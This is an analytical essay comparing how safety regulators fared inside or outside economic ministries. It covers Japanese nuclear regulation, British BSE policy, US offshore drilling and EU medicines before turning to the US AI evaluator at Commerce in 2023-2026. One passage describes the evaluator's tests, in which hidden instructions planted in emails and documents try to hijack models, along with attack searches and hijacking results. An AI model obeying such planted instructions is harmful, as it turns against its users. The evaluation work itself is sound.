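The commission called this regulatory capture. TEPCO understood its plants better than the regulators did and used that advantage to delay or weaken new rules, while METI's policy of promoting nuclear power gave NISA little reason to resist. However, one of the commission's most damaging examples concerns the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was not part of METI. It had told the operators that they need not plan for a long blackout, and then asked them to write the justification. Being outside the industry ministry clearly did not protect a regulator from capture by itself. Kurokawa's commission similarly warned that new names and new people would not solve the problem.

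In September 2012, parliament replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for fixed terms with parliament's consent. The authority is part of the environment ministry, but the ministry does not direct its decisions. The law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Parliament also rewrote the reactor law to make old plants meet new standards. In 2014, the authority absorbed a technical organisation that had supported NISA.

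The new regulator became independent before it had enough technical skill. In January 2016 an IAEA team said the regulator had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed stronger technical competence. Fox News reported that its inspections were reactive and inflexible, that inspectors lacked free access to plants, and that Japan's 150 inspectors took a two-week course while America's 1,000 trained for two years. IAEA experts had already criticised the inspection system in 2007, so the weakness persisted for several years after the ministry's control ended. Parliament changed the inspection law in 2017, and the new system began in 2020. That January a follow-up team from the IAEA (2020) found significant progress but still wanted improvements on workers' radiation exposure and transport safety.

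The Nuclear Regulation Authority's latest review took place in January and February 2026, and it received the report in May, according to its *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA that the reviewers had observed "a highly independent regulator". This praise deserves limited weight because it comes from a government's summary of a review of its own regulator, the IAEA exists partly to promote nuclear energy, and the IAEA also praised NISA in 2007.

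The authority's decisions are better evidence. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In November of that year, Tsuruga 2 became the first reactor to fail a review under the new rules. The authority refused to let it restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. A regulator that refuses to let a large company run an expensive plant, in a country short of energy, is not doing whatever the industry wants.

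Ties to the industry remain, though. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by an anti-nuclear group, criticizes the authority for borrowing more staff from private companies than it did in 2012. Some come from the firms it regulates and their subcontractors, and work in its licensing department. They are not allowed to handle their own employer's business, and the group concedes that they are a small share of the authority's 1,064 employees. Even outside METI, the authority needs people who understand reactors, and most of them work for companies that own or build reactors.

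### British beef and mad cow disease

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had to help farmers and food companies prosper and keep food safe. Late in 1986 its veterinary laboratory identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). In the first half of 1987 officials restricted information about the disease, partly because they feared losing exports.

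The ministry did take precautions. In 1988 it banned the feed containing animal remains that had spread the disease, and in 1989 it banned the riskiest cattle organs from human food. An expert committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported that year that the disease was most unlikely to endanger people, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras.

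On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new form of the human brain disease CJD, and that BSE was the most likely cause. Beef sales collapsed, and the European Union banned British beef exports within a week. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. After ten years of reassurance from the government, consumers believed its one serious warning at once. This was rational, because a ministry with an interest in selling beef has little reason to exaggerate the danger of eating it.

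Lord Phillips, a judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in October 2000. He concluded that the government had not lied, since ministers and officials believed the risk was remote, and that the ministry's policy had not favoured farmers at consumers' expense. But he thought the campaign of reassurance was a mistake. It left people feeling betrayed, and it weakened the precautions, because those carrying them out did not think lives depended on them. In 1995 inspectors found that some slaughterhouses were leaving pieces of spinal cord in carcasses. Just Food adds that delays in appointing expert committees held up action in the early days of the disease.

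Critics thought Phillips had been too kind. The New Statesman called the ministry the real culprit and said it hardly considered consumers' interests. A writer in The Independent doubted that Phillips had grasped the politics of agriculture, given how much the governing Conservatives relied on farmers' votes. In the Commons debate on the report (Hansard, 2001), one MP said that farmers and the victims' families felt "bitterly betrayed" by the lack of an apology.

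Phillips and his critics may disagree less than they seem to. According to The Independent, Phillips thought the government had weighed a remote risk to health against the obvious damage that admitting doubt would do to the beef industry. An honest official responsible for both safety and the industry would do the same, even without putting farmers first, because the official would consider their losses when deciding how much uncertainty to reveal. A body with no responsibility for beef sales would have had less reason to consider those losses. However, two successive chief medical officers, who worked for the health department, also told the public that beef was safe to eat. Officials who fear causing panic can give false reassurance even if they have no duty to promote an industry.

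Britain created the Food Standards Agency before the Phillips inquiry finished, through the Food Standards Act of 1999. The agency opened in April 2000. It is a government department led by a board instead of a minister, and it reports to Parliament through health ministers. The Act lets it publish its advice, including advice to ministers. Its first chairman, the zoologist John Krebs, held board meetings in public and made a point of explaining what the agency did not know. In 2002 it told consumers that BSE might in theory have reached sheep, but did not advise them to stop eating lamb.

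The agency has surveyed consumers since its first year, and it reported growing confidence in its work by the middle of the decade. In the early 2020s, about three quarters of survey respondents who knew something about the agency trusted it to ensure food was safe. These results are encouraging but prove little about the move, because the surveys started with the agency and so provide no comparable figures for the old ministry. Confidence had also fallen so low after 1996 that some recovery was likely under any arrangement, particularly as the epidemic was fading. Confirmed cases in British cattle had dropped from about 37,000 in 1992 to under 1,500 in 2000, mostly because of feed controls that the agriculture ministry had introduced.

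Separation also had a drawback. In 2010 a new government took nutrition policy in England away from the agency and gave much of food labelling to the environment and farming department. The National Audit Office found that this division of duties confused the people who had to respond when horsemeat turned up in beef products in 2013. The 2010 changes also showed that a government can remove subjects from an agency even if it has its own statute and board.

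### The American offshore drilling agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and regulated the safety of their rigs. Interior Secretary James Watt created this combined agency in 1982 because the US Geological Survey had neglected revenue collection. The Survey had left the job to its 11 regional offices, and it never mattered much to an agency of scientists. A commission estimated that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

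On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. American offshore operations had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the previous 35 years.

President Obama appointed a national commission, which in January 2011 blamed both the companies' management and the regulator. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission as saying that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. The reasoning was that leases and production brought in money, and strict safety rules slowed both down. The commission found that making one office responsible for both leasing and safety had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and had made the agency more susceptible to outside pressure.

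In May 2010, without waiting for the commission, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS split into three parts. The revenue office became separate that October. Leasing went to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, but those two did not separate from each other until October 2011.

### Carrigan's case against the usual explanation

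Christopher Carrigan found statistically that agencies with combined missions tend to perform worse, but he does not think combined missions explain the Gulf oil disaster. According to *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), The Regulatory Review's report on a seminar he gave, the revenue staff at MMS were tax and business professionals in Colorado, while the engineers and inspectors worked near the Gulf, mostly in Louisiana. The two groups had so little to do with each other that they struggled to exchange basic production data, which makes it hard to see how the revenue staff could have corrupted the inspectors.

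The agency's notorious scandals were also mainly on the revenue side. In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported on a programme of about 50 people that collected payments from companies in oil and gas instead of cash. Nine of the 19 accused workers had accepted gifts, and two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. After the spill, many people thought these reports described the safety inspectors, who worked in another division a thousand miles away.

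*Reform in Real Time*, by Carrigan, puts more weight on politicians and voters. Among the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified, Carrigan counted 22 that dealt substantially with regulation from 1982 to 1995, but only one from 1996 to 2009, and that one was mainly about drilling on land. In 1995 Congress waived royalty payments on new deep-water leases, although the technology to drill safely at such depths did not yet exist. Both George W. Bush and Obama wanted more offshore drilling. In 1990, Americans who put the environment ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who put growth first by almost four to one, but by early 2010 those who put growth first led by 15 percentage points. On this view, MMS did roughly what politicians and voters wanted, and a separate safety agency would have faced the same demands.

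Carrigan's argument is strong on revenue and weaker on leasing. MMS kept the tax collectors apart, but it deliberately combined leasing and safety in what he calls one tightly knit programme. He points out that hardly anyone had complained about that combination before the spill. But if Congress held only one hearing on regulation in 14 years, and that one was about drilling on land, the lack of complaints may show only that nobody was examining the arrangement. Leasing is also the part of MMS that most resembles an economic ministry with an AI evaluator, because the people who wanted a company's investment worked in the same programme as the people who checked its equipment.

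The political explanation and the commission's are also compatible. Politicians can push any safety agency toward production, and may find this easier when its own leasing staff want the same thing. Carrigan's evidence shows that the pressure existed, but it cannot show how a separate safety bureau would have responded in 2008, because there was no such bureau then.

### The split and the merger of 2026

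Carrigan calls the break-up largely symbolic. Leasing and safety staff kept the same computer system and New Orleans office, and a task force identified 49 points where the two bureaus depended on each other, so that work between them could continue. One senior official said staff would still be able to "walk down the hall" to settle problems with colleagues.

The rules changed far more than the organisation did. In October 2010 new regulations required more testing of blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, and independent checks on well design. Another rule made companies adopt formal plans for managing safety. MMS and the oil industry's trade association had worked on such plans since the early 1990s, and MMS began writing a rule in 2006, but the government made the plans compulsory only in response to the spill.

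The agency that issued both rules still handled both leasing and safety, and did so for another year. Separating the two jobs therefore cannot explain the rules, and a combined agency could regulate strictly once the president and the public wanted it to. Separation might still have helped to enforce the rules after the public lost interest, which happened quickly. By March 2011, Americans who prioritized growth over the environment outnumbered those who prioritized the environment by 18 percentage points, a slightly wider margin than before the spill.

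The record of the separate safety bureau is mixed. *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the bureau had not fully fixed the weaknesses in investigation, environmental compliance and enforcement that inquiries had identified after the spill. It still lacked procedures with clear criteria for when to take enforcement action. A year later GAO attributed the bureau's difficulties largely to poor coordination and a lack of commitment from its leaders. GAO's assessment improved only after a new director, Scott Angelle, had carried out a programme of more than 180 actions, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. The bureau therefore did not do its job very well in its first several years, even though it was independent of leasing, and a change of management seems to have helped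 it more than the break-up had. Under Angelle it also relaxed some of the rules on well control in 2019, so it became more lenient as its management improved.

No later spill has come close to Deepwater Horizon in size, but such disasters are too rare for this to be strong evidence that separation worked. If one happens every 35 years on average, the chance of none in the bureau's nearly 15 years is about 66%. If separation had halved the risk, the chance would be 81%.

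The United States has now reversed half of the reform. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that reunited leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that reviews had traced the disaster mainly to failures by companies, not to the structure of MMS. The second claim is selective, given what the national commission wrote about leasing and safety. The order leaves revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest, although revenue collection already had little to do with the other work and the commission worried most about combining leasing and safety.

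Four Democratic lawmakers asked GAO to investigate the merger, according to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026). They feared losing a "firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety. The lead investigator of Obama's commission called the plan "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, who spent many years as an offshore regulator, thought safety could still be a priority if Interior designed the new agency properly.

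Undoing the separation won't cleanly show what effect it had, because too much else is changing. The administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, and the new agency also has to lease tracts for seabed minerals. In August, Interior proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). Critics could blame the merger for that proposal, but the Trump administration had tried to roll back the Arctic requirements once before, when leasing and safety were still in separate bureaus.

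### European medicines

The European Medicines Agency assesses new drugs, and the European Commission approves them for sale. Until 2010, the Commission's enterprise directorate, whose main concern was the competitiveness of European industry, was responsible for the agency and for medicines policy. That year the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, moved this responsibility to the directorate for health and consumers.

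In September 2014 Jean-Claude Juncker, the incoming president of the European Commission, planned to move responsibility for medicines and medical devices from the health directorate back to the industry directorate. Health groups and members of the European Parliament objected that the industry would gain influence over decisions about patients' safety. In October Juncker agreed to leave medicines with the health directorate, saying that they were not goods like any others. Medical devices still moved to the industry directorate and stayed there until the next Commission returned them to the health directorate.

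The agency's legal duties, budget and scientific committees stayed much the same throughout, so this case tests the effect of a parent department more cleanly than any of the three disasters. The same continuity may have limited that effect, because experts from national regulators assess the medicines, and a different directorate in Brussels doesn't change who they are or what evidence they see. The parent probably matters more when it drafts new laws or decides how much the agency should depend on industry fees. The 2014 dispute at least shows that people outside the Commission cared which directorate was in charge, even without a scandal.

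### What else changed at the same time

| Reform | When the safety work moved | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese nuclear safety | 2012 | A rewritten reactor law, compulsory upgrades, more technical staff |
| British food safety | 2000 | A new statute, a power to publish advice, an epidemic already in decline |
| American offshore drilling | 2010 (revenue) and 2011 (leasing) | Stricter rules, a larger budget, new industry safety bodies |
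| European medicines | 2010 | Very little |

More money could explain part of the American improvement. Three weeks after the explosion, the administration asked for $29 million in emergency funds, which Congress approved. The administration later requested new budget authority 36% above its original request for 2011. If a government gave a combined agency a third more money, stricter rules and new leaders, inspections would probably improve without any reorganisation. Carrigan's statistics suggest that separation has some effect of its own, though the way governments choose which agencies to combine may distort the statistics.

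Governments reorganise regulators after a catastrophe, when performance and public trust are at their lowest, so the following years are likely to look better whatever they do. The famous cases also tend to leave out regulators that failed despite being separate.

Separation may also have mattered because it prompted the other reforms. Parliaments seldom find time to rewrite a safety law for an agency that stays where it is, but a new agency needs a statute, a budget and a head. Britain's food regulator got its power to publish because Parliament had to pass an Act to create the agency. If reform usually happens this way, a government that wants to insulate its evaluator might reasonably move it, even if the move does nothing by itself. The offshore rules of 2010 are a counterexample, because a combined agency issued them under existing law.

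Each of the bodies created after the three disasters could also give orders. Japan's nuclear authority can keep a reactor shut, the American safety bureau could stop work on a rig, and British food inspectors can enter a slaughterhouse without the owner's consent. None of these bodies therefore risked losing access to the companies it examined when it left its ministry. AI evaluators depend on companies' consent, so these cases don't show whether they would lose access outside an economic ministry, which is the main drawback that defenders of such ministries predict. Even legal powers did not always guarantee access, as Japanese inspectors still could not enter nuclear plants freely four years after their agency had left METI.

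The agriculture ministry's work on BSE is the closest match to an AI evaluator's work, because much of the damage came from what the ministry told the public about a product. Part of the remedy was a power to publish advice without a minister's permission, which an AI evaluator could use even if it had no authority to give companies orders.

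## The US evaluator inside the Commerce Department, 2023 to 2026

President Biden had the Commerce Department create CAISSI in 2023, and it has kept its access to leading American developers through a change of president and two changes of name. In June 2026, however, it was ordered to stop publishing its reports on AI models. The order reportedly came from the White House, on security grounds, so it does not clearly support the theory that a ministry responsible for economic growth hides bad news.

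### A fast start and a narrow escape

The office published its first test of an unreleased model about a year after it opened. Congress has still not passed a law establishing it, so an evaluator that had to wait for one might not exist yet. But this speed was not unique to Commerce, since the June 2026 presidential order gave the NSA a role in testing just as quickly.

The claim about political protection has better support. Axios reported that in early 2025 the office narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The administration also proposed cutting NIST's budget, although MacKenzie noted that it planned to maintain funding for AI research. When Lutnick renamed the office in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic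 Researcher*), but he kept the testers.

A minister who dislikes regulation can keep an evaluator by presenting it as a service to industry, and a commerce secretary can do this more convincingly than a health secretary. This is probably the best evidence that the Commerce Department protected the office, though bipartisan support in Congress may have mattered as much.

This protection did not bring the office much money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story published by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the office also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

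### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to testing in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements allow the government to test models before and after release and to do related research. Commerce said it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the president's AI plan. The terms of testing can therefore change with the parent department's policy, even if neither the company nor the evaluator asks for it.

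Signing up five large developers is a good record for an office that cannot compel anyone. Supporters of economic ministries would credit the companies' trust in Commerce, but the companies may have been expecting compulsory tests, since the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering whether to require clearance for new models. A company that expects such tests has reason to join a voluntary scheme while it can still negotiate the terms, whichever department runs it. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* also describes an agreement with UK AISI, but that office was in an economic ministry at the time too, so the two agreements can't show whether the type of ministry mattered.

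Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", but its testing agreement with Commerce survived. This suggests that a company will cooperate with a commerce department even while it is in a dispute with a defence department. But Mitchell also mentions a report that the NSA, which belongs to the defence department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview during the same dispute, even though the model was so good at hacking that the company had offered it to only about 40 organisations.

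The access has produced some useful work. OpenAI said that testing with NIST had uncovered two new vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. Such findings benefit the company as much as its users, so they are weak evidence of how the office would handle a finding the company wanted to keep quiet.

Transformer reports that later in May the department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Two people told Transformer that the testing continued. But outsiders lost an official description of what the companies had agreed to, which they need to judge, for instance, whether a company can object to a report. This is the only step toward secrecy in 2026 that sources attribute to Commerce itself, and the department did not cite security. Though minor, it fits the critics' theory better than the more famous order that followed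 in June.

### The testers

The office is small, but many people think it has some of the best technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. The staff's reports support that reputation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a Chinese model, uses several of the staff's own tests. In one, a model has to rewrite software tools in a different programming language. In another, it works in a simulated office where emails, calendar entries and documents contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it. A separate program searches for attacks tailored to each model. Before comparing scores, the staff also reproduced some of the developer's published results to check that they had set the model up properly.

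OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISSI found, and the same is true of Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos and Fable models. CAISSI may have found less, which would be unsurprising given its budget, or it may have reported flaws that the companies did not publish. Either way, the public learned little about these models from the expertise inside the ministry.

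The department also probably doesn't deserve much credit for the recruits, because people who want to test unreleased models for the American government have had few other places to work. The best test would be whether such people still join and stay when the department's leaders interfere with appointments, as they began to do in April 2026.

### Two directors in four months

In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the office, but he lasted only four days. Sources disagree about who removed him. Mitchell's unnamed sources said that Commerce picked another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A Commerce official said that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Both accounts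 may be true, since departments often have to announce decisions that the White House has made.

If the reported motive is correct, Burns lost the job because he had worked for a company that was out of favour, which is close to the opposite of capture by industry but could do as much damage. An evaluator has to recruit from a handful of AI companies, and researchers at any of them may now wonder whether their employer's next quarrel with the government will lose them a public job. There is a respectable argument against appointing someone who has just worked for a company that the office tests, but if that was why Burns lost the job, the department could have raised it before choosing him, and would presumably have applied it to people from every company.

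Fall had been an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary and, before that, head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. In April Commerce announced him as CAISI's next director, and the statement Mitchell quotes does not call the post temporary. He resigned in July. A department official then said everyone had understood from the outset that he would serve only for an interim period, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but AP found in November that they still had not.

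Having NIST's director in charge keeps the testers close to measurement specialists, but Raman also has a large agency to run. Lewis found that managers with more time in the job ran better programmes, which suggests that the turnover did harm even if each departure had an innocent explanation.

### The order to stop publishing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the testing of advanced models, on 2 June 2026. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the office to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the order. The newspaper relied on several unnamed sources, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the National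 Cyber Director in the White House, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The reported reason was a growing fear that people could misuse models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

If this account is right, the person who stopped the reports was not responsible for economic growth and was not worried about sales. Commerce's own office lost out, and some officials complained to the *Journal* that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the dispute was probably partly about which office should do the work. The motives are still not entirely clear, because the *Journal* described the order as a victory for both Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose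 main concern is the economy.

There is no public sign that a company asked for the halt, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. Companies may like a voluntary tester because they fear a compulsory one, but a voluntary tester that cannot publish its findings is less useful to them for advertising their safety.

Fear of misuse is a good reason to leave the testers' methods out of a report, but a weaker reason to leave out their conclusion.

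A complete halt also changes what readers can infer from a missing report. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, when everyone knew that the office withheld only bad results, a missing report implied a 69% chance that the model was dangerous. If the office withholds every result, that chance falls to 20%, the same as for an untested model. The order therefore helps companies whose models did badly and hurts those whose models did well, whether or not anyone intended this.

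Budd (2026), a Republican senator, defended the testers as a trusted resource for American companies. In a letter published on 30 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he urged the White House to let the testers publish as much of their research as possible. He addressed it to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, not Lutnick, so he evidently thought the White House had made the decision.

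### Reports on Chinese models

The halt was partial. On 17 July the office published its assessment of GLM-5.2, by the Beijing company Z.ai, and six days later one of Kimi K3, by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, which it had tested with UK AISI. AP's statement in November that the office had stopped publishing its research is therefore slightly overstated. NIST also lists newer guidance from CAISSI, including a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do, which is open for comment until February 2027.

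Before the June order, the office's public work had concentrated on Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. As far as NIST's news pages show, every assessment published in 2026 was of a Chinese model. The June order may therefore have changed less than the headlines suggested, because the public was already learning about American models mainly as points of comparison for foreign ones.

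An innocent explanation is that many Chinese models are open-weight, so the testers don't need permission and have no company secrets to protect. But the work also suits Commerce. NIST has the office assess the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and NIST wants American dominance of international standards. The GLM-5.2 report also includes the rise in Z.ai's market value from $7 billion to $65 billion in about six months, which has no obvious bearing on the model's safety. The theory of agencies with several tasks predicted roughly this, since a report that a foreign rival has weak safeguards serves both safety and growth.

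A mixed purpose does not make the results wrong. The testers found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. A ministry that promotes American technology had no reason to invent either finding, so readers can give them some weight. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The testers placed it well below the older Opus 4.6 on their own programming test. Outsiders cannot repeat that test, because the office keeps it private to stop developers from training on it. GLM-5.2 also scored lower on a public programming test, but the gap was smaller, at 75% against 87% for Opus 4.8.

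To compare safeguards, the testers ran the American models with the filters that companies place around them for the public. They downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers, so they did not test any filters that Z.ai might use on its own service. The report acknowledges that tests of that service could give different results. The comparison is fair for judging the risk from criminals, who can also download the model, but it may mislead a company choosing between two online services.

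The Kimi K3 report was quicker and narrower. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, and a week later the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the model's performance in a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. British involvement probably makes the result more believable, since Britain has less to gain from American sales, though it is hardly neutral about China.

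These reports also disclosed some of what the June order was supposed to protect. In the GLM-5.2 report's test of how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and the Chinese model scored 21%. Officials evidently did not consider all information about an American model's hacking ability too dangerous to publish. They may still have been consistent, since a score is much less useful to an attacker than a working method. But if such scores can appear in a report on a Chinese model, it is hard to see why they cannot appear in a report on an American one.

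Members of Congress liked the office's work on China and wanted more of it. Budd's letter praised the office for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick that the office no longer published findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. The GLM-5.2 report covers only abilities, hijacking and safeguards. If Commerce had only wanted to embarrass Chinese rivals, it would surely have kept the subject that embarrassed them most. A shortage of staff or the lack of a permanent director may explain the omission better than any strategy.

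### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, days after the halt became public, Commerce used its power over exports under a 2018 law to require an American AI company, Anthropic, to obtain a licence for the public distribution of two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5. Anthropic disabled the model (Sy, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, 2026) and restored access on 1 July.

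A government might want an evaluator for this kind of decision. Commerce had testers who could measure what the model could do and a bureau with the legal power to restrict it. According to Transformer, the testers seem to have examined the model days before it went offline, and someone briefed Fall on its abilities. But their results apparently had little influence. The people who mattered included Bessent, the president's chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently mattered less. *Politico*'s list of officials who joined the first discussions, which Transformer repeats, includes Lutnick and the head of Commerce's export controls, but nobody from CAISI. Fall met Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday to discuss technical matters. CAISI also had only a minor role when the government delayed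 and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In June the commerce secretary had less standing than defenders of economic ministries assume, and nobody had to consult his testers. An evaluator in any other department might have done no better, because the president's circle was now making the decision.

The episode is also a problem for critics, because a ministry devoted to growth restricted one of the country's best products at considerable cost to its maker. A captured agency would not do that. But the White House was already hostile to Anthropic, so the restriction does not show that Commerce would act against a company the president liked. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic to restore access, and another White House official pushed for terms that suited the industry.

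The episode may matter most for Commerce's future access to models. After June 2026, every developer knew that the department testing its models could also stop their distribution, so Commerce no longer looked like a department that would never punish business. A company might reasonably worry that a candid demonstration of its model's abilities could be used as evidence for the next licence requirement. No developer has publicly ended its agreement, and the threat of export controls could also make companies more cooperative, but Commerce would then be getting access much as a regulator does.

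### Toward the White House

Around April, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross, to help manage the office. Commerce had therefore apparently given Cairncross a say in running its evaluator about two months before he reportedly helped to stop the office's reports. When the plan to put three of the office's senior officials under the two men came out in October, a White House official explained that coordination with Commerce had been poor and that the office's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI, according to Reuters, which cited The Information.

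AP reported on 8 November that the office's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim is plausible, but its sources were two former officials, who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions. Critics feared officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being nearer to the president might bring the office more influence and money. The export-control episode gives the second argument some force, since an office that nobody consults has little to lose by moving closer to the people who make decisions.

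These White House offices have meanwhile moved closer to the intelligence services. Jay Clayton, who oversees America's spy agencies as Director of National Intelligence, also became the president's chief AI adviser in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In late November, DiMolfetta (2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*) reported that Clayton would also temporarily run the National Cyber Director's office while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for that post, awaits Senate approval. CAISSI formally remains part of NIST, whose director is its acting head, but its staff may now answer in practice to White House officials whose main concern is security.

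### What the parent department caused

| Event in 2026 | Who reportedly decided | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|
| Burns loses the directorship (April) | The White House | Chose him, then announced his replacement |
| Website drops the new agreements (May) | Commerce | Removed the section and gave no reason |
| Halt to model reports (June) | White House officials, including Cairncross | Had reportedly invited Cairncross to help run the office |
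| Export controls on Anthropic (June) | The president's advisers, with Lutnick less important | Issued the restriction |
| Fall resigns (July) | Fall | Said that his post had always been temporary |
| Staff report informally to the White House (autumn) | The White House | Had reportedly invited two of its officials to help run the office |

Most of the damage in 2026 came from above the Commerce Department, which contributed mainly by failing to prevent it. No source describes Lutnick objecting to the halt or defending Burns, although ministers sometimes object in private. A secretary whose priorities are investment and trade may not want to ask the president for favours on behalf of a small testing office. An energy or defence secretary with other priorities might be just as reluctant, but a minister whose reputation depended on finding dangers might be less so.

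The choice of which models to report on is the most likely way that Commerce itself shaped what the public learned. In 2025, before Mythos existed and before the White House took much interest in testing, the department narrowed the office's agenda, which came to include competition with foreign systems. As a result, the office published a series of competent reports on Chinese models and hardly anything comparable on American ones. This could have happened without anyone suppressing a report. Nor does it prove that Commerce's control made the difference, because the office may have sent American companies critical findings that they asked it to keep private, and an evaluator outside Commerce would have had to respect the same requests.

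Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is inside the government. Drafts from before June 2026 would show whether department officials delayed or softened reports on American models when no security official was involved. Outsiders are unlikely to see such papers soon. In November the National Cyber Director's office refused to release key documents on the new testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

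Commerce has one more conflict of interest. It runs a National AI Center, which connects American AI companies with federal buyers (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). The center plans to work with the government's purchasing agency on evaluating AI products, and CAISI has its own agreement to support the same agency's evaluations. One part of the department may therefore be helping a company win a contract while another part tests its model. There is no evidence that this has affected a result.

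### Would a statute or another home have stopped the halt?

A law requiring the office to publish would have made the June order harder to give. Cairncross and his colleagues would have had to break the law or rely on an exception in it. Such a law would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, which they could have tried to use. NIST used a similar clause in the law on building failures to withhold data about the collapse of Building 7.

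The Pentagon's weapons testing office shows that even a clear legal duty to publish may not be enough. The law requires the office to post its annual reports to Congress online. In 2026 it restricted the reports, including material that had been public for years, to people with a defence department identity card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). When Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested, they could at least demand something specific that the law required. Budd was writing about an office with no such duty, and could only ask the White House to allow what it could.

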